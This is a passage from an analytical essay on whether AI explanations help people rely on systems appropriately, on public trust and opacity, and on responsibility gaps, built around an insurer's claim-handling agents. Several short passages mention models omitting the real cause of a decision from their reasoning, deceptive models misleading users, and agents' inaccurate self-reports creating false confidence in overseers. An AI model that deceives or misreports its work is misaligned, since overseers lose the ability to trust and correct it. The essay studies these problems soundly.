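The employee who approves the insurer's claims might do better if her screen gave a reason for each refusal, but a sensible-sounding reason could easily make her more likely to approve a wrong one. Hopes for such explanations are high, and Zhu and colleagues treat interpretability as a foundation of both trust and safety in agentic systems. Beside the burst pipe claim, however, she might read a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong refusal: the photographs show gradual staining, which suggests a slow leak, and the policy excludes slow leaks.

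### More trust and better trust

Much of the research on trust calibration, the match between people's trust and what a system deserves, builds on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of how people rely on automation. They treated trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) summarises their account as a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. One step doesn't always lead to the next, so someone who reports little trust in a system may still follow it.

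An example with numbers shows why more trust isn't the same as better trust. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 claims, such as whether the policy covers it, and gets 80 right. The employee either follows the AI or overrules it. As there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. If she follows the AI at rate *a* when it is right and at rate *b* when it is wrong, her number of correct decisions is

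80*a* + 20(1 − *b*).

| What the employee does | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Follows it in most cases | 90% | 90% | 74 |
| Follows it more, after reading explanations | 95% | 95% | 77 |
| Matches her overall trust to its accuracy | 80% | 80% | 68 |
| Tells right answers from wrong ones | 95% | 50% | 86 |

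An explanation that raises her score from 74 to 77 also raises her trust in the AI, and its designer could truthfully report that it improved her decisions. But she now catches only one of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of two, and the insurer would score higher, at 80, by using the AI alone. She would do even worse if she followed the AI in 80% of cases because it is right 80% of the time, without being able to tell which cases to overrule. Of these employees, only the last scores higher than the AI would alone.

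An employee outscores the AI only if the mistakes she corrects outnumber the right answers she overrules. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right in 99 cases out of 100, the employee in the last row would score between 94 and 95. However, the score counts all mistakes equally, whereas an insurer might accept several needless payments to avoid one wrong refusal.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this ability. In 20 of them, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their decision. Without the initial decision, a researcher can't tell whether someone followed good advice because she recognised it as good or because she already agreed. Ten of the studies therefore measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they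 keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The insurer couldn't calculate either number for its employee, because she sees the agents' answer first. Asking her how much she trusts the agents wouldn't replace these measures, since people can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

### From apartments to mazes

Early experiments seemed to favour explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight of them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help from an AI that scored 87%. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can improve people's scores simply by making them agree with it more often.

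Bansal and colleagues then ran a fairer test, with 1,626 people and AIs about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. On every task, people with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, even when human experts wrote them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This did not happen with the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

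Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found similar problems with a model that anyone could read, which suggests that poor explanations are not the only cause. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

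People who saw a formula that priced apartments from just two inputs were better at predicting its prices, but no more likely to follow it when they should have. On apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where the formula's price was far too high, people who could see how it worked were less likely to correct it. They seem to have had too much to look at, because the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout. This result counts against the hope that interpretable models will make supervisors more alert, since few models will ever be as interpretable as this one.

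Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because on hard mazes checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when people earned more money for correct answers.

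This applies to the insurer's problem. To check the AI's sentence about gradual staining, the employee has to open the photographs and look for stains, which is most of the work of judging the claim herself. If the AI marked the supposed stain on the photograph, she could check it in seconds.

### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

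It did matter whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In a study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, an AI got 73%, and the two together reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI again got 73%, but people managed only 55%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the insurer might gain more from having an experienced claims handler work with the AI than from improving the AI's explanations.

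Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. As of October 2026, people working with an AI still did better than people working alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people working with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

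Explanations did better in the newer analysis than in the old one. In experiments where the AI explained itself, people improved more over working alone. This finding is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. It is also little evidence that explanations help people trust an AI the right amount, because people would improve just as much if they blindly agreed with a strong AI more often. The gains over people alone were in fact larger where the AI was better at the task than the people were.

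### Fluent reasons

Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, and readers find it hard to tell the good reasons from the bad. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's answer with its explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal confidence, which the readers couldn't see, was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. It evidently contained useful information about the models' mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

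Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low, did help. The researchers simulated this afterwards by keeping only the responses to explanations with suitable wording. People's confidence then corresponded more closely to whether the model was right, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better answer. In the yes-or-no example, recognising a mistake is enough to correct it, but with four options people still have to work out which of the other three is right.

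These experiments used older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Newer models may give better explanations, but people probably still find longer ones more reassuring.

Park and colleagues planted flaws in longer written reasoning to test whether people would notice them. They showed each of 800 people one case, made up of a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% where it contained made-up information, and only 39% where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the system, which depended much more on whether they agreed with its verdict.

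This is a severe test because nobody can look up the right answer to a moral question. But the result for omissions is worrying for agents in general, since faithfulness tests show that models often leave the real cause of a decision out of their reasoning. Park and colleagues' readers could at least have found the gap by comparing the text with the picture. If an email about an old stain had influenced the insurer's reading agent and the agent had left it out of its reasoning, the employee would have nothing on her screen to compare the reasoning with.

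### Showing what an agent did

An agent's explanation may have to cover dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present these steps, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent works in a web browser and lists each action with a summary and screenshots.

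In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. People found the record long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

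The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart shows little besides that process, which can look reasonable even when a detail such as a ticket price is wrong.

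In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and compared this version with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

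With so few people, chance could explain both the time saved and the two extra correct judgements. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is the only effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Similarly, people who missed silent defects in code were usually sure of their work.

The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklists from the agent's own account, with a green tick for each requirement it reported meeting, so people saw a tick even when that report was wrong. One participant complained that a tick looks like complete certainty.

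*ReTrace* (2025) turned a model's reasoning into diagrams to make it easier to follow. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text and did no better with the diagrams, but the questions were so easy that there was almost no room to improve.

### Reasons, confidence and evidence

Explanations fail in these experiments for several reasons. They persuade people whether or not the AI is right. Checking them takes effort, and someone with approval fatigue is unlikely to make it. An explanation can also be unfaithful, in which case even a careful reader is checking something that played no part in the decision.

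The insurer could choose what to show the employee by asking whether each item would look different if the AI were wrong. The sentence about gradual staining mostly fails this test, because an agent that has mistaken a burst pipe for a slow leak can write it as fluently as one that has correctly identified a slow leak.

A good estimate of the AI's confidence would pass more often. Suppose the AI that gets 80 of 100 claims right is confident about 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and unsure about the other 40, of which 23 are right. If the employee accepts the 60 and decides the other 40 herself with 80% accuracy, she gets 57 + 32 = 89 right. That is more than the 86 in the earlier example, and she has to read only 40 claims.

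The experiments are less encouraging than this arithmetic. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, although they cite only one study for this. Showing uncertainty can help only if people do better than the AI on the doubtful cases, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants couldn't. It also doesn't help people catch confident mistakes, and the example has three of these. In a workflow, the confidence shown may even come from a different step than the one in doubt. The policy agent's high confidence that the policy excludes slow leaks could be justified, even though the reading agent's record is doubtful.

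Evidence that the employee can check for herself is more likely to help her trust the agent the right amount. She can see that a photograph of a broken pipe doesn't match the words "slow leak", whatever the agent wrote about it. Hossain and colleagues' approval screens, which link each request to the events behind it, are the most promising example so far. But showing evidence on the screen isn't enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations, or just a fluent style, as a sign of accuracy. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed the kind of information the participant would have relied on.

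The insurer could also make the employee think before she sees the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis list this "cognitive forcing" among the measures that helped, and in one of the apartment experiments, people who made their own estimate first were better at correcting the transparent formula. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing people to think has also made them reject more correct advice. Suppose the employee now follows the AI 60% of the time instead of 90% when it is wrong, but also 80% instead of 90% when it is right. She then catches eight of its mistakes instead of two, but her score falls from 74 to 72. The insurer might still accept the lower score if the mistakes she catches are wrong refusals.

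### A model that teaches its user

Most of these explanations are the same for everyone and end after one message. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over a long conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts to that. The person should come away with a better mental model of how the AI behaves.

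The insurer's employee might ask the reading agent how it distinguishes a burst pipe from a slow leak. If the agent inferred that she didn't know how much weight it gives to old stains, it could show her a few past claims in which a stain changed its answer. She would learn something about a whole class of claims, which she couldn't learn from the reason for a single refusal. Her later checks could also be quicker, because she would know where to look.

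This depends on the model being willing and able to describe itself accurately. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching, and that direct inspection of a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering parts of its computation. A model hiding something would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. Their examples of such conversations are hypothetical, although they build on earlier work that taught chess grandmasters concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero.

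The method is also hard to evaluate because each person's replies shape the explanation they get, so researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change one part of it. Kim and colleagues think language models could stand in for people in some tests, but they still want to measure whether the conversations help people with real tasks. That seems essential, because a model that knows what someone believes is also well placed to persuade them.

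The insurer could run such a test itself by giving the employee 100 claims with known answers after the lessons and comparing how often she follows the agent when it is right and when it is wrong. Testing whether she can predict what the agent will do wouldn't be enough, though it would be easier. The people who saw the two-input apartment formula predicted its output best, but they were no better at catching its mistakes.

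## Does opacity cost AI the public's trust?

Users and the wider public have very different evidence about AI. The employee who approves the insurer's claims sees hundreds of the agents' results and can form a view of how good they are, while the customer with the burst pipe sees one letter. She didn't choose the agents and may not know they exist. The same person can belong to both groups, trusting a chatbot with her emails while objecting to an AI that decides her insurance claim.

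### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim". People can trust too much, as those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

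A customer could judge the insurer's competence, reliability and honesty without understanding a neural network. She could learn something about the first two from how many refusals the insurer later reverses. Honesty depends mostly on the company's conduct, such as whether it admits that software made the decision.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill argued that the real threat to trust is deception, not secrecy. Publishing more information may not help, because people may be unable to check it, and those who know their words will become public may distort the truth. People place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and test it. By that standard, sending the customer the record that reads "slow leak", next to her own photographs, would help her a lot, while publishing the reading agent's billions of numbers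 would not help her at all.

If O'Neill is right, a loss of trust isn't always harmful. People who are wary of an opaque system that often makes mistakes are judging it correctly.

### What the surveys measure

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the consultancy KPMG partly funded the study. They asked people how willing they were to trust AI by relying on its output or sharing information with it, and found that 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%.

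Americans have also become more worried about AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the increase in concern in Pew's surveys happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%, and it has hardly changed since. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains the timing better than opacity does, since neural networks were no easier to understand before then.

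Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. Young adults in particular had become more sceptical about how businesses use AI and how it affects jobs. The public opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, usefully compiles findings from Pew, Gillespie and colleagues, the polling company Ipsos and others, but it is not separate evidence.

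None of these questions isolates worry about opacity. Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 possible harms, but not about being unable to find out why an AI did something. Most people were at least moderately concerned about each of the 13, including cybersecurity (85%), misinformation (82%), job loss (80%) and inaccurate results (77%). In its question about concern, Pew doesn't ask for a reason. Morning Consult, a polling company, mainly measures trust in AI by asking whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*), which is closer to a question about companies than about models.

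Opacity could still explain some of these answers. Someone might fear inaccurate results because nobody can check the AI's reasoning. But opacity can't easily explain why trust differs between countries or between uses of AI. In Nigeria, 79% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% in Finland, although people in both countries can use many of the same chatbots. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, and medical AI can be just as opaque as other kinds.

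Gillespie and colleagues also estimated what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor, at 0.62, was a combination of confidence in the institutions that use AI and a belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. Expected benefits came next at 0.23, then AI literacy at 0.11 and concern about risks at −0.08. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks that people trust AI because they trust the institutions around it, since one of the questions about safeguards asked whether there were enough of them to make people comfortable with the use of AI, which is almost a question about trust. Also, 83% of people weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so their belief that the rules are adequate can't be based much on knowledge of them.

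The literacy figure reflects people's training and how well they feel they understand and can use AI in general, so it doesn't measure opacity either. Someone can score highly and still not know why an agent refused her claim.

### A billion users who say they are wary

More than a billion people now use AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% used it regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the United States, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found people using chatbots more than ever. Four months later, its other survey found 52% more concerned than excited. The consultancy EY concludes in *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) that adoption depends on "what people do, not what they say", and that a "meaningful minority" already let AI make decisions.

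O'Neill was similarly suspicious of polls. People told pollsters that they didn't trust companies or professionals, but they still drank tap water and asked for operations. Those who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. Judged by their behaviour, most people who use a chatbot trust it with something, even if they tell pollsters they don't.

The public may trust AI too much. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

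O'Neill qualified her argument by noting that when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of whether they trust. A user can close the chatbot, but a policyholder can't ask for a different reading agent, and changing insurers won't help if the others use agents too. The billion users are therefore good evidence about trust in chatbots but very weak evidence about trust in agents that make decisions about other people.

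### Experiments on opacity and disclosure

In seven studies for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues described uses of AI to 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They asked how important it was that people could explain the AI's decisions in non-technical terms, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was about 3.7 in representative samples from both countries. Explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce. Only one study compared AI that made decisions with AI that only made recommendations, and people rated explanations about equally important for both.

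The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The questions covered five uses of AI, including reviewing insurance claims. On average, people favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when the stakes were high, although that difference was extremely small in the larger of the two studies, which had 1,344 participants.

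This result is weaker evidence against interpretability than it sounds, because one end of the slider was an AI that is never accurate, which is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. An insurer is more likely to face a choice between, say, an opaque model that gets 96% of claims right and an interpretable one that gets 94%, and the slider doesn't show which one people would choose.

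People who had longer to think gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports on citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss an issue before they reach a view. Jurors tended to put accuracy first in healthcare but valued explainability at least as much in other areas. They thought explanations helped people improve their prospects and helped humans find and correct bias. The distinction makes sense, because a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, whereas someone turned down for a job wants to know what to do differently. A refused insurance claim seems closer to the job example, because the customer needs to know what to dispute.

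Both studies measured what people value, which isn't the same as what makes them trust AI. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to measuring trust. People avoided an AI's joke recommendations when the AI seemed opaque to them, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans. So opacity can put people off, at least when the stakes are low.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether admitting to using AI lowers trust in the person who admits it, such as a supervisor or professor. It did so consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and that the loss of trust was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and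 thought AI was accurate. In UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, two researchers describe an earlier pair of experiments in which disclosing AI authorship of news articles also reduced trust.

The participants learned that someone had used AI, not how the AI worked. The results therefore don't show that explaining a model reduces trust, though they are sometimes taken as a case against transparency. A professor who admitted to grading essays with a perfectly interpretable model might well lose just as much trust.

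The findings also don't show that hiding AI use is wise, since being found out reduced trust more than disclosing it did. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is below one half. An insurer that sends thousands of refusals should expect somebody to find out. O'Neill would add that trust isn't worth protecting if it survives only because customers don't know about the AI. The trust penalty may also shrink as AI becomes ordinary, though the researchers left that open in their account for the University of Arizona.

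None of these experiments tested whether giving members of the public a more interpretable model increased their trust in it or in the organisation using it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how opacity can work together with an institution's conduct. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to look for childcare allowance applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. As Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores without being told what had raised them. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

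Once the authority suspected a family, it could stop the payments and demand the whole allowance back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over something as small as a missing signature. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer, and some who obtained their files found many pages blacked out. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

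A more interpretable model would have changed the first part of this story. An official could have seen that, say, an applicant's income and citizenship had raised the score, and might have asked whether those were grounds for suspicion. Without the reasons for a score, an official has no basis for questioning it, and parents don't know what they need to rebut.

But the authority didn't need interpretability research to know that the model used citizenship, because people there had chosen the inputs. The demands for full repayment came from the way officials and courts applied the law, and people also decided to withhold the files. Some families got into trouble without a high score, because officials stopped payments to hundreds of parents as a group when they suspected a childminding agency. With a readable model, the authority might have picked out fewer innocent families, but it could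 have treated those families just as badly.

Nussberger and colleagues mention a scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An institution that doesn't want to answer for a decision can claim that its software is inscrutable even when it is easy to understand.

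These cases also suggest that O'Neill's contrast between deception and secrecy needs correcting. The Dutch authority could have destroyed parents' trust without lying, by refusing to give them anything they could check. That fits her view that trust depends on checking, but it makes secrecy a more serious problem than her slogan implies.

### Trusting what nobody around you understands

People rely on many things they can't explain. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and few passengers know how an aircraft's flight controls work. Regulators examine trial results and designs before approving medicines and aircraft. Doctors and pilots report problems afterwards, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and injured people can seek compensation.

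The public seems to want similar arrangements for AI. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, most people agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its accuracy and reliability were monitored (84%), a human could correct or override it (84%), they knew who was accountable when something went wrong (82%), or an independent third party provided assurance (74%). Such statements are easy to agree with, and the list didn't include an explanation of how the system works, so the answers don't show whether people would prefer one.

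An inspection shouldn't increase trust just because it took place. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit should support trust only by revealing who is trustworthy. O'Neill likewise says people with enough time and experience should judge the evidence independently, and warns that accountability systems can distract professionals from their real work. An auditor who checked only that the insurer's employee had approved every batch of forty would find a perfect record, but wouldn't learn whether the employee had reviewed the batches carefully.

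The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because passengers can rely on engineers and inspectors who understand the aircraft, while nobody understands the insurer's reading agent in that way. Medicines are a closer match, because regulators can approve a drug based on trials without knowing how it works. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the danger in this "intellectual debt". A drug that nobody understands may be safe alone but harmful in combination with another, and Nussberger and colleagues expect the same risk to grow where several AI systems interact, as the insurer's three agents do.

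The institutions around AI are also less developed than those around medicines and aircraft. Stanford HAI found that documented AI incidents were increasing and that developers of the most widely used kinds of model became less transparent in 2025. It also found no standardised data that track explainability over time, so nobody can check whether public trust rises when models become easier to explain.

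Interpretability would therefore most plausibly raise public trust indirectly. Few customers would read an analysis of a model's internals, but an inspector might, and could discover that the model was using citizenship or old stains in a way its owner had missed. If the inspector were independent and published both good and bad results, the public would have a better reason to trust the systems that passed. This is an inference from how other industries work, and no survey or experiment has yet confirmed it for AI. Trust could also fall, because an inspector who can see more may find more faults, and by O'Neill's standard that fall would be appropriate.

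Companies can offer redress without waiting for any of this. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. The insurer could promise to pay any disputed claim of up to 500 dollars unless a claims handler had looked at the photographs within a week. Careless refusals would then cost the insurer money, so customers would have some reason to believe it when it said they were rare.

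## Who is morally responsible for harm nobody could foresee?

Suppose the insurer pays for the burst pipe after all. The customer has her money, but she may still feel that somebody wronged her and want to know who. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that when a machine learns its own behaviour, the answer may be nobody. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
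2. Learning machines sometimes cause harm that neither their makers nor their users could control or foresee.
3. The machine can't deserve blame either.
4. So sometimes nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. For example, if you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

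A manual can't describe what a machine will learn after it is sold. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale.

### Where opacity comes in

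Opacity mainly limits what people can know. Engineers can read the rules in an expert system and correct a bad one before it does harm. Matthias points out that with a neural network, they can only run tests and draw conclusions from the results. They also can't see what the network has failed to learn.

Part of the argument holds even for a system that is unpredictable but not opaque. If an elevator recorded every new rule in plain English, its manufacturer still couldn't have known at the time of sale what those rules would be. But the building's manager could read that the elevator now skipped the 34th floor on Mondays, and she would have no excuse for leaving that rule in place. If the elevator were opaque, she couldn't check its rules, so she would have the same excuse as the manufacturer.

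The insurer's reading agent fits the argument less well than the elevator does. The agent can save notes, but the numbers inside a language model normally stay the same after its release. Someone could therefore have tested the same model that later misread the photograph. Nobody foresaw the error because nobody could find it by reading the numbers, and nobody happened to test a similar photograph.

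### Who had control, and who knew?

The insurer's employee had some control, since she could have sent the claim back, but she saw nothing on her screen that gave her a reason to. The model's developer could have trained it differently but knew nothing about this insurer's claims. The manager who chose batches of forty is harder to excuse, because he could have known that some claims would go wrong, even though he couldn't have known this would be one of them.

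Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge. He argues that even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, a particular one could still make an error, so we can't use the figure to decide who is responsible. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. People rightly blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though she doesn't know which child she might hit. An insurer that settled claims by rolling dice couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that nobody can predict a roll.

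The claim that a machine can't deserve blame is easier to accept, at least for current systems. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a system that works without instructions at each step, while Kant used it for a being that can live by principles it has thought about and endorsed. They argue that no current AI is autonomous in Kant's sense, and that blaming a failure on an agent's "autonomy" draws attention away from the people who set its permissions.

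*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) examines how far people can hold machines responsible. The insurer can retrain its agent or stop using it, but neither would give the customer what she would get from a person who understood the mistake and was sorry for it.

### Blame for using it at all

If nobody can predict what a system will do, perhaps the fault lies in using it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. The manager can't foresee a particular crash but is still to blame, because he "could and should have known better".

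Matthias partly anticipates this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis.

Suppose the insurer's human claims handlers wrongly refused 100 claims in every 10,000, and tests show that the agents would wrongly refuse 50. Switching to the agents doesn't look reckless, since it would halve the number of wrong refusals. But careless handlers deserved blame for some of the 100, while perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the 50.

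The insurer is still responsible for some of the harm, because it knows that about 50 customers will lose out, even if it doesn't know which ones. It is to blame if it makes appeals difficult or gives its employee no time to look at photographs. The responsibility gap covers only the wrong refusals that would still happen after reasonable precautions.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller that people already accept some harm for which nobody deserves blame. Bridges, for example, occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided it reduces the overall risk, treats each person fairly, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

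Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, what counts as proper care with an opaque system. Engineers know from long experience what makes a bridge safe, but the insurer may be unable to tell whether its agents treat some customers unfairly. They also object to letting technical experts decide how much risk is acceptable, because the experts may honestly believe they did enough when the public reasonably disagrees.

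### Responsibility as part of a job

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. In Matthias's account of the manual, the user similarly accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. The insurer might name its head of claims as the person who answers for every refusal. The customer would then know whom to ask, and the head of claims would have a good reason to care about batch sizes.

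But a promise can't give her control or foresight. If she can't change the agents or switch them off, the insurer has appointed someone to take the blame, and Matthias's objection that this is unjust would still apply. The arrangement makes more sense for duties to explain, apologise and put things right, because a person can owe those without having done anything wrong.

### Is there really a gap?

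Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology, so people can still ask for answers and change how things are done even when the usual kind of blame doesn't fit. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp also deny that there is a gap in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They say that either nobody is to blame for a harm, or the designers, manufacturers, regulators and others behind the machine are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a lack of control that leaves machines riskier than is morally acceptable.

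Someone who thinks there is a responsibility gap can accept much of this, including that people can still ask questions and improve the software. Their argument is that some harms seem to call for blame even though nobody deserves it, and a more flexible idea of responsibility doesn't make anyone deserve it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when such gaps occur and why they would be bad. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no more sense to speak of a gap that needn't concern anyone than of a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about wording, because Königs could drop the word "gap", say instead that nobody deserves blame, and still ask why that is bad.

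Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a better answer because they name consequences. If people who build and run AI can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful. Victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people angry about a harm may look for a scapegoat.

### Many hands

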